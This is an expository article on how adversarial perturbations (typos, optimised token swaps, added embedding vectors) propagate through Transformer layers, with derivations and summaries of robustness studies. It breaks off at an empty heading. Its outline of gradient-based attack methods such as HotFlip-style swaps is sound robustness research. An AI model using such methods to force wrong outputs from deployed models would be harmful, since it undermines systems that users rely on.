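# How adversarial perturbations spread through the layers of a Transformer language model

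## How a change in the text reaches the embedding layer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong answer. For a language model, the change may be a misspelling, a swapped word, or a vector added to the numbers that represent the words. Natural perturbations, such as typing errors, can cause the same failures. Most current language models are Transformers, networks that pass their input through a stack of similar layers. A perturbation enters at the bottom of the stack and must pass through every layer before it can change the answer at the top.

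Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, describe a sentiment classifier that labels the film-review sentence "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness" as positive. Swapping two letters in "beautiful" to make "beuatiful" changes the label to negative. If a separate word-recognition model corrects the spelling first, the label is positive again.

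One explanation of such errors is that the misspelled word at first changes only a few of the model's internal vectors, but this change grows from layer to layer. By the late layers that settle the answer, it is large enough to disturb attention, the operation through which each word takes in information from the others. Attention then spreads over more words, and the ones that matter for the answer ("triumph", say) receive less of it, an effect known as attention dilution. If the change does grow and dilute attention in this way, removing it before it grows should prevent the error. Any such removal is a form of denoising.

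The corrected review is consistent with this account but is weak evidence for it, because a classifier given the original sentence returns the original label regardless of how its layers process the misspelled version.

Parts of the explanation come from outside language modelling. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) added denoising blocks to the intermediate layers of image networks. *An Effective Fusion Method to Enhance the Robustness of CNN* (2022) argued that perturbations grow with depth in an image network, so denoising belongs in the shallow layers. In machine translation, *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations* (2021) added noise to a Transformer's embeddings and trained each layer with an extra reconstruction loss meant to stop the noise from propagating. *TALAN* (2026), a paper on adapting language models to particular tasks, mentions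 growth with depth as a general expectation for deep residual networks, not as a measured result.

### From text to an answer

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding layer is a table with one row of numbers for every entry in that vocabulary. It replaces each token with its row, so a sentence of T tokens becomes a list of T vectors. To represent token order, BERT (a 2018 model used in much of the early robustness work) and GPT-2 add a position vector to each embedding, while many newer models rotate vectors inside the attention computation by an angle that depends on the position.

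From here on, each token position carries a running vector, the residual stream. Every layer has two sublayers that read the stream and add their output to it. Leaving out the normalisation steps:

h ← h + Attention(h)

h ← h + MLP(h)

The attention sublayer moves information between positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. Because each sublayer only adds its output to the residual stream, a change in the embedding stays in the stream unless a later sublayer adds something that cancels it.

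Attention assigns a weight aⱼ to each token that a position can attend to. The weights add up to one, and the output is the weighted average Σ aⱼvⱼ, where the model computes each vector vⱼ from token j. Perturbing a token changes the weights as well as vⱼ, because the model computes both from the perturbed vectors. If only vⱼ changed, to vⱼ′, the average would move by aⱼ(vⱼ′ − vⱼ), so a large change to a token with a high weight would do the most harm. *ProTransformer* (2024) measured distances in BERT on film reviews and found that the tokens attackers insert tend to lie farther from the clean attention output than the tokens they replace.

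Encoders and generative models classify text differently. In an encoder such as BERT, every position can attend to every other, and a small classification head turns the final vectors into one score per class. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, build a sentiment classifier by putting a two-class head on a Transformer encoder. In a generative model, each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so a typo cannot affect the vectors before it. The final readout turns the last position's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. To classify text, the user asks for a label and reads the token the model produces. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, test generative models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and always take the highest-scoring next token. This description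 fits arithmetic word problems less well, because the model writes many tokens before the final number and a perturbation can cause an error at any of them.

### Added vectors, chosen tokens and ordinary noise

The most direct perturbation adds a vector to the embeddings and leaves the text alone. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the one-step version of this from images to text, using a recurrent network that predates the Transformer. Let e be the embeddings of the whole sentence joined into one long vector, and let L be the loss, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient g = ∇ₑL points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The perturbation is a step of length ε in that direction:

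δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

The formula rests on a linear approximation, L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ. Among all vectors no longer than ε, the one parallel to g makes g · δ largest, and the loss then rises by about ε‖g‖. (Miyato and colleagues write a minus sign in front, because their g is the gradient of the correct label's log-probability, which an attack has to lower.)

A random vector of the same length as δ has a much smaller effect because, in a space with many dimensions, it is almost perpendicular to the gradient. One of their data sets has about 20 words per text and 512 numbers per word, or roughly 10,000 dimensions, so the first-order effect of a random vector there is typically about one hundredth of the effect of δ.

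An attacker needs the model's weights to compute g and control of the running program to insert δ. Published weights are enough only for the first step. The attacker also cannot type e + δ as input, because it matches no word. Miyato and colleagues therefore offered their method as a way to train better classifiers, not as a defence against attackers, whereas Slim and colleagues consider attacks by an insider or through a compromised device. These vectors are useful for studying layers because the experimenter can set their exact size and the number of tokens stays the same.

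An optimised token swap, by contrast, produces text that anyone can enter. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, find the swap with the same gradient. Replacing token a with token b at position i changes the embedding there by E[b] − E[a], where E[·] is a token's row in the embedding table. The linear approximation then predicts that the loss will rise by

(E[b] − E[a]) · gᵢ

where gᵢ is the part of the gradient that belongs to position i. HotFlip's own formula takes the derivative with respect to one-hot inputs (vectors with a 1 for the token present and 0 everywhere else), which comes to the same thing when the model looks its embeddings up in a table. One forward and one backward pass yield the estimate for every possible swap, and the attacker picks the highest. Computing the exact effects would take a forward pass for each swap, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*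 (2021) points out.

The gradient gives only a rough estimate of how a swap will change the loss, because two rows of the embedding table can lie far apart and the loss is not linear between them. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the gradient only to shortlist 50 tokens per position. They then try each token in the model and keep the best one if it raises the loss. In GPT-2, with swaps at up to 30% of positions, a shortlist of 100 gave a mean loss of 11.65, compared with 8.91 when they tried only the top candidate.

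Swapping a word to raise the loss may also change what the sentence means, and then a different answer is not an error. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a film-review classifier (a convolutional network), they allowed only replacements with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace the most common function words. In one scathing review, they changed "good" to "terrific" and the classifier got it wrong. Under these constraints, they could construct only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had got right. Chan and colleagues' attack, by contrast, maximises only the loss.

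Natural noise comes from typing, scanning or speech recognition and is unrelated to the model's loss. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) simulate six kinds, including typos, scanning errors and homophones. *RTD-Guard* (2026) proposes an attack detector based on the hypothesis that an attacker's substitutions work together to flip the answer, while random changes to a few tokens usually shift the model's confidence only a little.

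A misspelling such as "beuatiful" could be accidental or adversarial. Pruthi and colleagues choose theirs by trying one permitted edit after another until the label flips. A single such edit per sentence reduced the accuracy of a BERT sentiment classifier from 90.3% to 45.8%. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) varied which word contained the typo. One keyboard typo in the word with the largest gradient reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.9% to 69.0% (70.3% in another of their tables). A typo in a random word reduced it to 86.1%, and one in the word with the smallest gradient to 91.7%. Most of the damage therefore came from the choice of word, so accuracy under randomly placed typos is a poor estimate of the worst case.

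### Why a small edit can be a large change

A small edit to the text can cause a large change in embedding space. The vocabulary usually has no entry for a misspelled word, so the tokeniser splits the word into pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", a single token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". In one of Sun and colleagues' film reviews, a typo changed "inspire" to "inspird", which BERT's tokeniser split into "ins", "pi" and "rd". The vectors for these three pieces may all be far from the vector for "inspire". The sequence also changes length, so every later word moves to a new position.

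How much the token sequence changes depends on the typo and the tokeniser. Adding an extra "s" to the end of "robustness" leaves the pieces "robust" and "ness" intact and adds a third. Sun and colleagues found that insertions were the least harmful kind of typo. *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, found that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to noise, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenisers with smaller pieces split the misspelled word more like the original.

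It is harder to show that the broken words, rather than the added length, cause the wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 500 arithmetic word problems that averaged 59 tokens. Adding fillers such as "um" lengthened the prompts to 63 tokens and lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 68.6%. Keyboard typos lengthened them to 62 tokens and lowered accuracy to 64.2%, while neutral padding of the same length lowered it to 66.2%. The two-point gap between typos and padding is small for 500 problems, and swapped letters left accuracy at 68.2% even though they fragmented the words just as much as keyboard typos. The losses are also far smaller than in the paper's main evaluation, where the same model at the same noise rate lost 18 points to keyboard typos and 28 to swapped letters. The paper's regression over 4,160 examples is better evidence. Fragmentation was the strongest single predictor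 of a correct answer turning wrong, and the association grew stronger after controlling for the number of added tokens.

But splitting alone does not have to cause failure. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on correctly written Chinese text cut into single characters, and performance dropped by only about 3% on each of two tasks. Zhu and colleagues found something similar when they gave Llama-3.3-70B text with simulated scanning errors. These errors broke up more words than swapped letters did, yet accuracy on 100 arithmetic problems stayed at 91% or higher, compared with 95% on clean text and 79% with swapped letters. They infer that the harm comes from pieces the model has rarely seen.

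### Comparing a clean run with a perturbed run

To follow a perturbation upwards, experimenters run the model on the original input (the clean run) and on the altered input (the perturbed run) and subtract. The displacement at a given layer and position is

d = h′ − h

where h′ is the hidden state in the perturbed run and h the one in the clean run. At the embedding layer, an added vector gives a displacement of δ. A one-for-one token swap gives E[b] − E[a] at a single position and zero everywhere else. The size of the displacement after a layer, divided by its size before, is that layer's gain, and a perturbation grows where the gain is above 1.

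Subtracting the hidden states of the two runs position by position is unreliable after retokenisation, because once "youneg" takes up two positions, each later position holds a different word in the two runs. Labiosa and colleagues instead average the hidden states over the whole input and compare the directions of the two averages, but this no longer shows where in the sentence the difference lies. Chan and colleagues cut both texts to the same number of tokens for one of their measures, and warn that equal length does not make the tokens correspond. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* adds a control in which the correct word is also split, so that "y" and "oung" are compared with "you" and "neg". Both versions then have the same length, and the remaining difference between them is due more to the typo.

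Activation patching directly tests whether a layer matters for the answer, which a large displacement at that layer does not prove. The experimenter copies an internal state from the clean run into the perturbed run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and checks whether the correct answer returns. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) does this with the residual stream, layer by layer. Chan and colleagues express the result as a recovery, (patched − perturbed) / (clean − perturbed), where each term is the value of an output measure such as the loss. A recovery of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it undid the whole effect. They use patching only for token swaps and reorderings, which keep the token count the same, because a copied state has to go into the same position it came from.

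The explanation also refers to late layers that determine the answer. "Decision layers" is a working label for the layers at which inputs that will lead to a wrong answer become separable from inputs that will lead to a right one. No part of the Transformer is designed to do this, so the position of these layers must be measured in each model. In Phi-3.5-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, Labiosa and colleagues found almost no separation up to layer 14 for most kinds of noise, and the clearest separation in layers 28 to 32. This shows where a failure becomes visible, but its cause may lie in earlier layers.

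## Why a small difference can grow or shrink from layer to layer

How large a perturbation is by the late layers depends on what each earlier layer does to the displacement. Let hₗ be the hidden state that enters layer l, with the vectors of all positions joined into one, and let fₗ(hₗ) be everything that the layer's attention and MLP sublayers add to it. The clean run and the perturbed run follow the same rule from different starting points:

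hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + fₗ(hₗ)

h′ₗ₊₁ = h′ₗ + fₗ(h′ₗ)

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the displacement after the layer:

dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + fₗ(hₗ + dₗ) − fₗ(hₗ)

This is exact. If dₗ is small, the last two terms come to about Jₗdₗ, where the Jacobian Jₗ is the matrix of derivatives of fₗ at the clean hidden state. To first order, then,

dₗ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₗ) dₗ

and after 32 layers

d₃₂ ≈ (I + J₃₁) ⋯ (I + J₁)(I + J₀) d₀

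Because the gains multiply, even gains close to 1 can have a large effect. Over 32 layers, a gain of 1.05 per layer increases the displacement to 1.05³² ≈ 4.8 times its original size, while a gain of 0.98 per layer reduces it to 0.98³² ≈ 0.52 times that size.

A real layer's gain depends on the direction of the displacement. Suppose a layer in a two-dimensional space stretches one direction by a factor of 1.5 and halves the perpendicular direction. If the next layer does the same with the two directions exchanged, the two layers together shrink every displacement to 0.75 times its original size, although each layer alone has a gain of up to 1.5. The gain also depends on the angle between the displacement and the layer's response, Jₗdₗ. A response 5% as long as the displacement gives a gain of 1.05 if it points in the same direction, but a perpendicular response has to be about 32% as long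 to give the same gain, because the two lengths combine like the sides of a right triangle. The displacement shrinks only if the response points at least partly against it. Jₗ also differs from input to input, so the displacement caused by the same typo can grow in one sentence and shrink in another.

The linear rule fails for large changes. Attention weights, for example, cannot exceed 1. If attention is split between two tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 0.5, and raising one score initially raises its weight by 0.25 per unit. For an increase of 1, the linear rule predicts a weight of 0.75, close to the true 0.73. For an increase of 4, it predicts 1.5, while the true weight is 0.98. Swapping or fragmenting a word may be too large a change for the rule from the start, in which case the Jacobian does not predict its gain.

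### What each part of a layer does to the displacement

The residual path, the I in I + Jₗ, carries the displacement forward unchanged, so a layer has a gain of exactly 1 if the perturbation doesn't change its sublayers' outputs. This holds for models that normalise the input of each sublayer, x + f(norm(x)). Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023) note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* that this design is now more common. The original Transformer normalises after the addition, norm(x + f(x)), so its residual path also passes through the normalisation.

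Normalisation rescales each position's vector to a standard size. The simpler of the two common versions, RMSNorm, computes

norm(x) = γ ⊙ √D · x / ‖x‖

where D is the number of entries in x, γ holds one learned scale per entry and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A small displacement therefore shrinks in proportion to the length of the hidden state it sits on. A displacement of length 1 has ten times more effect on the normalised vector if ‖x‖ is 10 than if it is 100. The formula also removes whatever part of the displacement points along x, because making x longer or shorter does not change x / ‖x‖. Layer normalisation, the older version, first subtracts the mean of the entries and otherwise works in much the same way.

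Attention passes the displacement on by several routes. Let sⱼ be the score of token j, the scaled product of the reading position's query vector and token j's key vector, and let v̄ = Σ aⱼvⱼ be the clean output. To first order, the output changes by

Σ aⱼ Δvⱼ + Σ aⱼ Δsⱼ (vⱼ − v̄)

The first sum is the change that comes through the values. It is a weighted average of the Δvⱼ, so it cannot be longer than the largest of them. The second sum is the change that comes through the scores, which move if the perturbation reaches token j's key or the attending token's query. Its size depends on how far the values lie from their average. A small shift in the scores can move the output a long way if the attended tokens' value vectors differ widely, but has no effect if they are all the same. Both sums also spread the displacement to positions that had none before.

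The MLP multiplies each position's normalised vector by a matrix W_in, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number (a "neuron") and multiplies by a second matrix W_out. For a small displacement, this amounts to

W_out · S · W_in

where the diagonal matrix S holds the slope of the nonlinear function at each neuron. With a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, the slope is 1 for active neurons and 0 for the others. The MLP thus amplifies displacements that strongly affect active neurons with large output weights, and it does not respond at all to those that affect only inactive neurons. A larger displacement can switch neurons on or off, and then S itself changes.

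### Absolute and relative growth

A displacement can grow in absolute terms while shrinking relative to the hidden state. Suppose the hidden state's length rises from 10 to 100 over the 32 layers while the displacement grows from 1 to 4.8. The absolute gain is 4.8, but the relative displacement roughly halves, from 0.10 to 0.048.

A perturbation's size relative to the hidden state matters more to the sublayers than its absolute size, because normalisation divides their input by the length of the hidden state. The same applies to the final readout in models that normalise before it, such as GPT-2. A growing hidden state also slows absolute growth. Suppose a layer responds to a displacement by adding a vector in the same direction and 5% as long, which gives a gain of 1.05. If the hidden state were ten times longer, the same layer would add only 0.5%, and the gain would fall to 1.005. The claim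 that perturbations "grow with depth" is therefore incomplete unless researchers state whether they mean absolute or relative size, and so are the measured divergence curves they cite for it.

### What is known about the worst case

A function's Lipschitz constant is its worst-case gain, the smallest K for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite K if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. The idea is easiest to see when every token is a single number and the score between tokens i and j is a·xᵢxⱼ. If xᵢ is 0, all of its scores are 0 and its output is the plain average of the N tokens. Moving xᵢ slightly away from 0 tilts the weights towards the tokens on one side, and the output changes at the rate

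a · Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the tokens. For the tokens 0, R and −R with a = 1, this rate is 1 when R is 1, 67 when R is 10 and about 6,667 when R is 100. No finite K covers all of these cases. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still gives the same verdict for single-head and multi-head attention.

Inside a Transformer, however, normalisation keeps the inputs of attention bounded, and on a bounded set attention does have a finite constant. For n tokens of length at most R, Castin and colleagues prove that the constant of one attention head is at most

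√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

where V is the value matrix, A combines the query and key matrices, and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. The bound grows like √n. One way to reach that rate is for all n positions to put their whole weight on the same token. A displacement of length 1 at that token then appears n times in the output, and n perpendicular copies of length 1 have a combined length of √n.

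To compare this with ordinary text, Castin and colleagues fed passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a news data set to BERT and GPT-2, and computed the worst-case gain of single attention layers for small changes around each input. In BERT, the gain grew roughly like n^(1/4), where n is the passage length, so a passage four times as long raised it by a factor of about 1.4, whereas √n growth would double it. Artificial inputs, with one vector set apart from n − 1 identical ones, produced the √n rate. In trained GPT-2, the gain could grow even faster than √n on real text, apparently because longer passages also had larger token vectors after normalisation. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R.

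Combining layers makes worst-case bounds far looser. The Lipschitz constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants, and a residual layer x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + K if f has constant K. With K = 1, the bound doubles at every layer and exceeds four billion after 32 layers. A difference grows by the full product only if the difference leaving each layer points exactly along the direction that the next layer stretches most. The example of the two exchanged directions shows that this need not happen.

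Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, show that a model's Lipschitz bound can be far larger than its ordinary behaviour suggests. They removed layer normalisation, replaced the other components that have no finite Lipschitz constant, and limited the weight matrices throughout training. A 145-million-parameter language model with a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. Over a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with this higher bound was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. This suggests that the model operates far from its worst case, but the evidence is indirect because activations measure the hidden state, not how far a perturbation moves it.

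A model with a lower bound can still be more robust. In the same paper, two small image classifiers both had clean accuracy of about 45%, but their bounds were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks became stronger. Both classifiers were plain MLPs, not Transformers.

A single matrix's average gain can also be much lower than its worst-case gain. If a matrix stretches one of 100 perpendicular directions tenfold and leaves the other 99 unchanged, its worst-case gain is 10, but its root-mean-square gain for random displacements is only about 1.4. An optimised perturbation is more likely than a typo to have a large component along the stretched direction, so a worst-case bound is more relevant to attacks than to natural noise.

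### Stability margins in attention

The variance in Kim and colleagues' proof reappears in a more recent theory of which tokens make attention unstable. Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026), in *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, model each embedding xₜ as an attention-weighted average of the earlier ones plus random noise:

xₜ = μₜ + εₜ

The weights in μₜ depend on xₜ itself, so xₜ appears on both sides. When every token is a single number, the noise changes with xₜ at the rate

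mₜ = 1 − a · Varₜ

where Varₜ is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier tokens' values. A small change in the noise therefore moves xₜ by 1/mₜ times as much: twice as much if a·Varₜ is 0.5, ten times if it is 0.9, and without limit as it approaches 1. The paper's name for mₜ is the margin, and the tokens with the smallest margin in a sequence are its "support tokens". For vectors, the matrix I − ΣₜA takes the place of mₜ, with Σₜ the attention-weighted covariance, and the unstable cases are those where its determinant is zero.

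This margin is not the gain of a Transformer layer, because a standard layer computes its attention weights from the previous layer's output, so its own output does not appear on both sides. Agarwal and colleagues prove that their extra term then vanishes in the deeper layers. The variance still plays the same role in a standard layer, where a changed query has more effect when the attended values are spread out.

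Agarwal and colleagues turned the margin into a training penalty on the embeddings and tested it on a 12-layer GPT with 27.5 million parameters. On Wikipedia text, the penalty barely changed clean perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better), with 15.57 for the penalised model and 15.53 for the ordinary one. Adding random noise to every embedding multiplied the perplexity by 776 in the ordinary model and by 365 in the penalised one. On a corpus of simple books, the factors were 413 and 131.

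These differences are large, but both models fail badly, and the differences have more than one possible cause. The noise had the same absolute size in both models, so the penalty could have reduced the harm just by making the embeddings larger. The theory allows this, because a larger variance lowers the penalty when a is negative. The experiment also used random noise and did not track the displacement through the 12 layers.

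### Subtracting one attention map from another

A layer's sensitivity on its own can be a poor guide to the sensitivity of a stack of such layers. Evidence for this comes from differential attention, a variant that computes two sets of attention weights, A₁ and A₂, and uses

(A₁ − λA₂) V

as its output, where V here holds the value vectors. The subtraction is meant to cancel attention that both maps give to irrelevant tokens. It might seem to cancel perturbations as well, but Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, show that it can do the opposite. Let ρ be the size of A₂'s gradient with respect to the input, divided by that of A₁, and let θ be the angle between the two gradients. The sensitivity of the combined map, relative to A₁ alone, is then

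√(1 + λ²ρ² − 2λρ cos θ)

With the usual starting value λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal size, this gives 0.2 if the gradients point the same way and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. The paper argues that training encourages opposed gradients because the subtraction sharpens attention most when A₁ rises where A₂ falls. In single-layer image classifiers, opposed gradients were more common than aligned ones.

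Those single-layer classifiers were also easier to attack than ones with standard attention. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, an attack that could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range changed 85% of predictions when λ started at 0.8, compared with 41% when it started at 0.5 and 42% when it started at 0.95. The formula predicts a steady rise with λ for opposed gradients of fixed relative size, so it does not explain the drop above 0.8, which Takahashi and colleagues attribute to excessive cancellation.

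In classifiers with 1 to 12 layers, attacks at 1/255 succeeded less often as depth increased, until the differential models were harder to attack than the standard ones. At 4/255, attacks succeeded at high rates against both. An attack that searches for the smallest change that flips the label also needed larger changes in deeper models. On the larger Tiny ImageNet data set, however, four-layer differential models were still easier to attack than standard ones at 1/255 (success rates of 28.2% and 23.1%), and the two were nearly level at 4/255 (63.2% and 64.9%).

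The paper explains the benefit of depth by multiplying each layer's Lipschitz constant L by a cancellation factor α below 1, which gives a bound of (αL)ᴰ after D layers. This formula does not support the paper's conclusion that differential attention must become the more robust design beyond some depth. The design with the smaller constant per layer (αL for differential attention) has the lower bound at every depth, unless the average constants change as layers are added. L also already includes the effect of the subtraction, so α is an extra assumption. The measured average sensitivity per layer rose with depth, even as small attacks became less successful. The case for cancellation across layers therefore depends on the attack results, which come from image models. Success rates alone also do not show in which layers the displacement shrank.

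### When every layer adds its own error

Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, gives a more direct view of compounding in language models. Rounding the weights introduces a new error eₗ at every layer, so the recursion becomes

dₗ₊₁ ≈ (I + Jₗ) dₗ + eₗ

An error introduced at one layer passes through every layer after it, so more layers can amplify or shrink an early error than a late one. If each layer had a gain of 1.05 and introduced an equal error in the same direction, the first 8 of 32 layers would account for about 41% of the final displacement, compared with 25% if the gain were 1.

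In *Activation Denoising*, Scholten, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) studied errors from rounding the weights of Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. The fastest rounding methods treat all layers in parallel, as if each received clean input. Slower, sequential methods adjust each layer to the errors already present in its input. Scholten and colleagues kept the parallel procedure but added a step before rounding. They injected random noise into a run of the unrounded model, used that run to compute a linear filter for each layer, and folded the filters into the weights. At 3 bits per weight, this closed 18% to 31% of the perplexity gap between the parallel method and the best sequential method. For the 8-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 9.94 to 9.81, compared with 9.51 for the sequential method.

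In the 1-billion-parameter model, the filter reduced the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of all 112 weight matrices. This norm determines how much a matrix amplifies random displacements on average. The improvement therefore fits the idea that lower average amplification limits how much differences compound across layers, but Scholten and colleagues leave adversarial, worst-case perturbations to future work.

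Scholten and colleagues also applied the sequential correction to only the first part of each model. Correcting the first quarter of the layers closed 40% to 60% of the gap, but closing the last few per cent required correcting most of the layers. Early errors could produce this pattern by growing as they pass through later layers. The pattern could also arise if late layers contribute little to the output, because their errors would then do little harm even at a gain of 1. The researchers mention both explanations but did not try to separate them.

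## What layer-by-layer comparisons of clean and perturbed inputs show

A typo or a swapped word enters the model only at the embedding layer, unlike the rounding errors of a quantised model, which enter at every layer. Experimenters can therefore follow a single initial difference through the later layers by comparing a clean and a perturbed run. Three studies from 2026 did this in open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Whether the difference seems to grow depends on the model and the perturbation. It also depends on the measure, because every measure misses some kinds of change.

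### How far the average hidden state turns

Labiosa and colleagues call their comparison of averaged hidden states layer-wise representation divergence:

LRD = 1 − cos(h̄, h̄′)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state of the clean run at a given layer and h̄′ that of the perturbed run. LRD is 0 if the two point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If the displacement of the average is at a right angle to h̄ and r times as long, then

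LRD = 1 − 1/√(1 + r²) ≈ r²/2

A relative displacement of 0.1 gives an LRD of only about 0.005. For small displacements, LRD grows roughly with the square of the relative displacement, so doubling the displacement roughly quadruples LRD. A curve of LRD over the layers therefore looks steeper than the growth in relative displacement.

LRD does not detect changes in length, because the cosine depends only on direction. It also averages over positions, so equal and opposite displacements at two positions cancel, and a change at one position out of 60 moves the average by only a sixtieth of the change's length. When attention carries that change to other positions, the average can move further even if the displacement has not grown at any single position. A rise in LRD can therefore come from spreading, from growth at each position, or from both.

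LRD can also fall while the displacement stays the same size. Suppose h̄ has length 10 and the displacement has length 1, at a right angle to it, so that LRD is about 0.005. If a layer then adds the same vector of length 30 to both runs, at right angles to both h̄ and the displacement, LRD drops to about 0.0005. Large values in a few dimensions can dominate a cosine in this way, and they are more common in some layers than in others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that two such dimensions appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, and dominate the variation among its hidden states.

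### Two patterns in five models

Labiosa and colleagues measured LRD in Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main test set was GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, with 200 or 500 problems per condition. They applied typos and scanning errors to 5% of characters, and whitespace changes, letter-case changes and speech-like errors to 10%. The sixth kind of noise replaced 20% of words with homophones, such as "there" for "their".

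The LRD curves had two shapes. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma-2-9B, LRD was high at the embeddings and in the early layers, and the middle layers then absorbed part of it. The paper's name for this is "spike-and-suppress". In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B, LRD built up towards the output, which the paper terms "late accumulation". To quantify the difference, Labiosa and colleagues computed a recovery rate, the percentage of the LRD at the embeddings that is gone by the last layer:

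| Noise | Phi-3.5 | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 39.5% | 34.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Scanning errors | 60.0% | 35.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Whitespace | 43.5% | 38.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Letter case | 47.5% | 36.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Homophones | 56.5% | 51.5% | 34.5% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Speech-like errors | 34.5% | 21.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

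These percentages make the absorption look stronger than it is, because LRD depends on the square of the relative displacement. A 60% recovery means the relative displacement is about 37% smaller at the last layer than at the embeddings, and a 21% recovery means it is about 11% smaller. The absorption also doesn't always last. In Gemma, LRD rose again slightly from layer 30 and jumped at the last layer.

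The values near zero are harder to interpret. If LRD is higher at the last layer than at the embeddings, the formula gives a negative recovery rate, but the table has none. Either LRD returned almost exactly to its starting level in these models, or the calculation set negative values to zero. The recovery rate therefore separates the two groups of models but does not measure how much LRD accumulates.

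Homophones are the exception. In all three late-accumulation models, the LRD they caused fell by more than a third between the embeddings and the last layer. This may be because a homophone is an ordinary word, so the tokeniser need not break it into unfamiliar pieces and the context can help correct it. Homophone noise also affected whole words and at a different rate, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

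The shape of the LRD curve seems to depend more on the model than on the task. Labiosa and colleagues also tested Phi-3.5 and Mistral on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and BBH (harder reasoning tasks). Within each model, the curves for the three test sets had nearly the same shape, with rank correlations above 0.95.

The gap between the groups also appeared with three kinds of noise that the main analysis did not use: inserted characters, swapped characters and keyboard typos. At the last layer, LRD was 0.016 to 0.023 in Phi-3.5 and four to five times as high in Llama-3, at 0.066 to 0.105. If the displacements were at right angles to the clean average, their relative sizes were about 0.2 in Phi-3.5 and about twice as large in Llama-3, at 0.4 to 0.5.

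### Larger models and deeper models

Because the five models came from five families, the two patterns could reflect differences between families. Labiosa and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within a family. For each model, they divided the average LRD in the deepest third of the layers by the average in the shallowest third. In Qwen2.5, this late-to-early ratio was 1.59 at 1.5 billion parameters, 2.90 at 7 billion and 4.10 at 14 billion. In Llama, it was 2.08 at 1 billion and 5.29 at 8 billion. These figures are averages over the six kinds of noise, but the ratio also rose with size for each kind, including homophones.

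Part of this rise may come from depth. If LRD grew by the same factor at every layer, doubling the number of layers would square the ratio. The larger Llama model has twice as many layers as the smaller one, and squaring the smaller model's ratio of 2.08 gives about 4.3, so depth alone could account for most of the rise to 5.29. The two models also come from different releases, Llama 3.2 and Llama 3. By the same reasoning, the ratio should rise from 2.90 in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, to about 6.2 in Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48. The measured ratio is only 4.10, which implies slower growth per layer in the larger model.

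Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B are easier to compare because both have 28 layers, and the ratio nearly doubled from the smaller model to the larger. This does not show that the larger model ends up with a larger displacement, because the ratio also rises if LRD in the early layers falls. In all three Qwen models, LRD peaked briefly in about the first four layers before the later build-up, so the shallowest third contains both a rise and a fall.

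### Predictions read off each layer

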